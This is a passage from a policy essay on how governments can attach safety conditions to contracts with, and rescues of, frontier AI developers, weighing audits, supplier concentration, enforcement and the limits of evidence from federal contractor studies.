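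A developer could quickly lose bargaining power if investors lost confidence. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments might then need a public rescue, and would accept terms it would refuse today. The Treasury's dividend rule is a useful model for those terms. For example, a government could gain the right to appoint a director if a rescued developer missed two outside safety audits. This rule would do little about a developer that chose a lenient auditor, because a careless audit is harder to identify than a missed one.

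Conditions can also reduce the number of suppliers. Suppose an agency requires every AI supplier to pay for a $2 million security audit. A developer that expects $50 million in profit from the agency will pay for it, while a start-up that expects $1 million won't bid. The agency then depends more on the large developer and will find it harder to punish later. The contractor rule limited this problem by exempting companies with fewer than 50 employees from written plans. An exemption is harder to justify if a small company's model could be as dangerous as a large one's.

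Governments can enforce conditions firmly. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic within days after the company refused to change its terms, and having other suppliers made that easier. An agency that had built all its systems around one company's model would have more reason to overlook a violation.

Miller's finding that effects can outlast a contract may also apply to some safety duties. A developer that hires a security team to satisfy the Pentagon will probably keep it, because the team also protects the company's models from rivals. The developer has much less reason to keep delaying releases for extra tests once no contract requires it, because it loses sales while it waits.

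The effect sizes in these studies can't be applied to frontier AI developers. Miller compared tens of thousands of workplaces and could count their employees every year. A similar study of frontier developers would be impossible because there are very few of them and the disasters that safety duties are meant to prevent are rare. Officials can check whether a developer has written a safety plan, but federal contractors wrote plans too, and a written plan doesn't show that a duty has worked. To find out whether a duty has made a model safer, officials would need to test the model themselves, with questions the developer hasn't seen.
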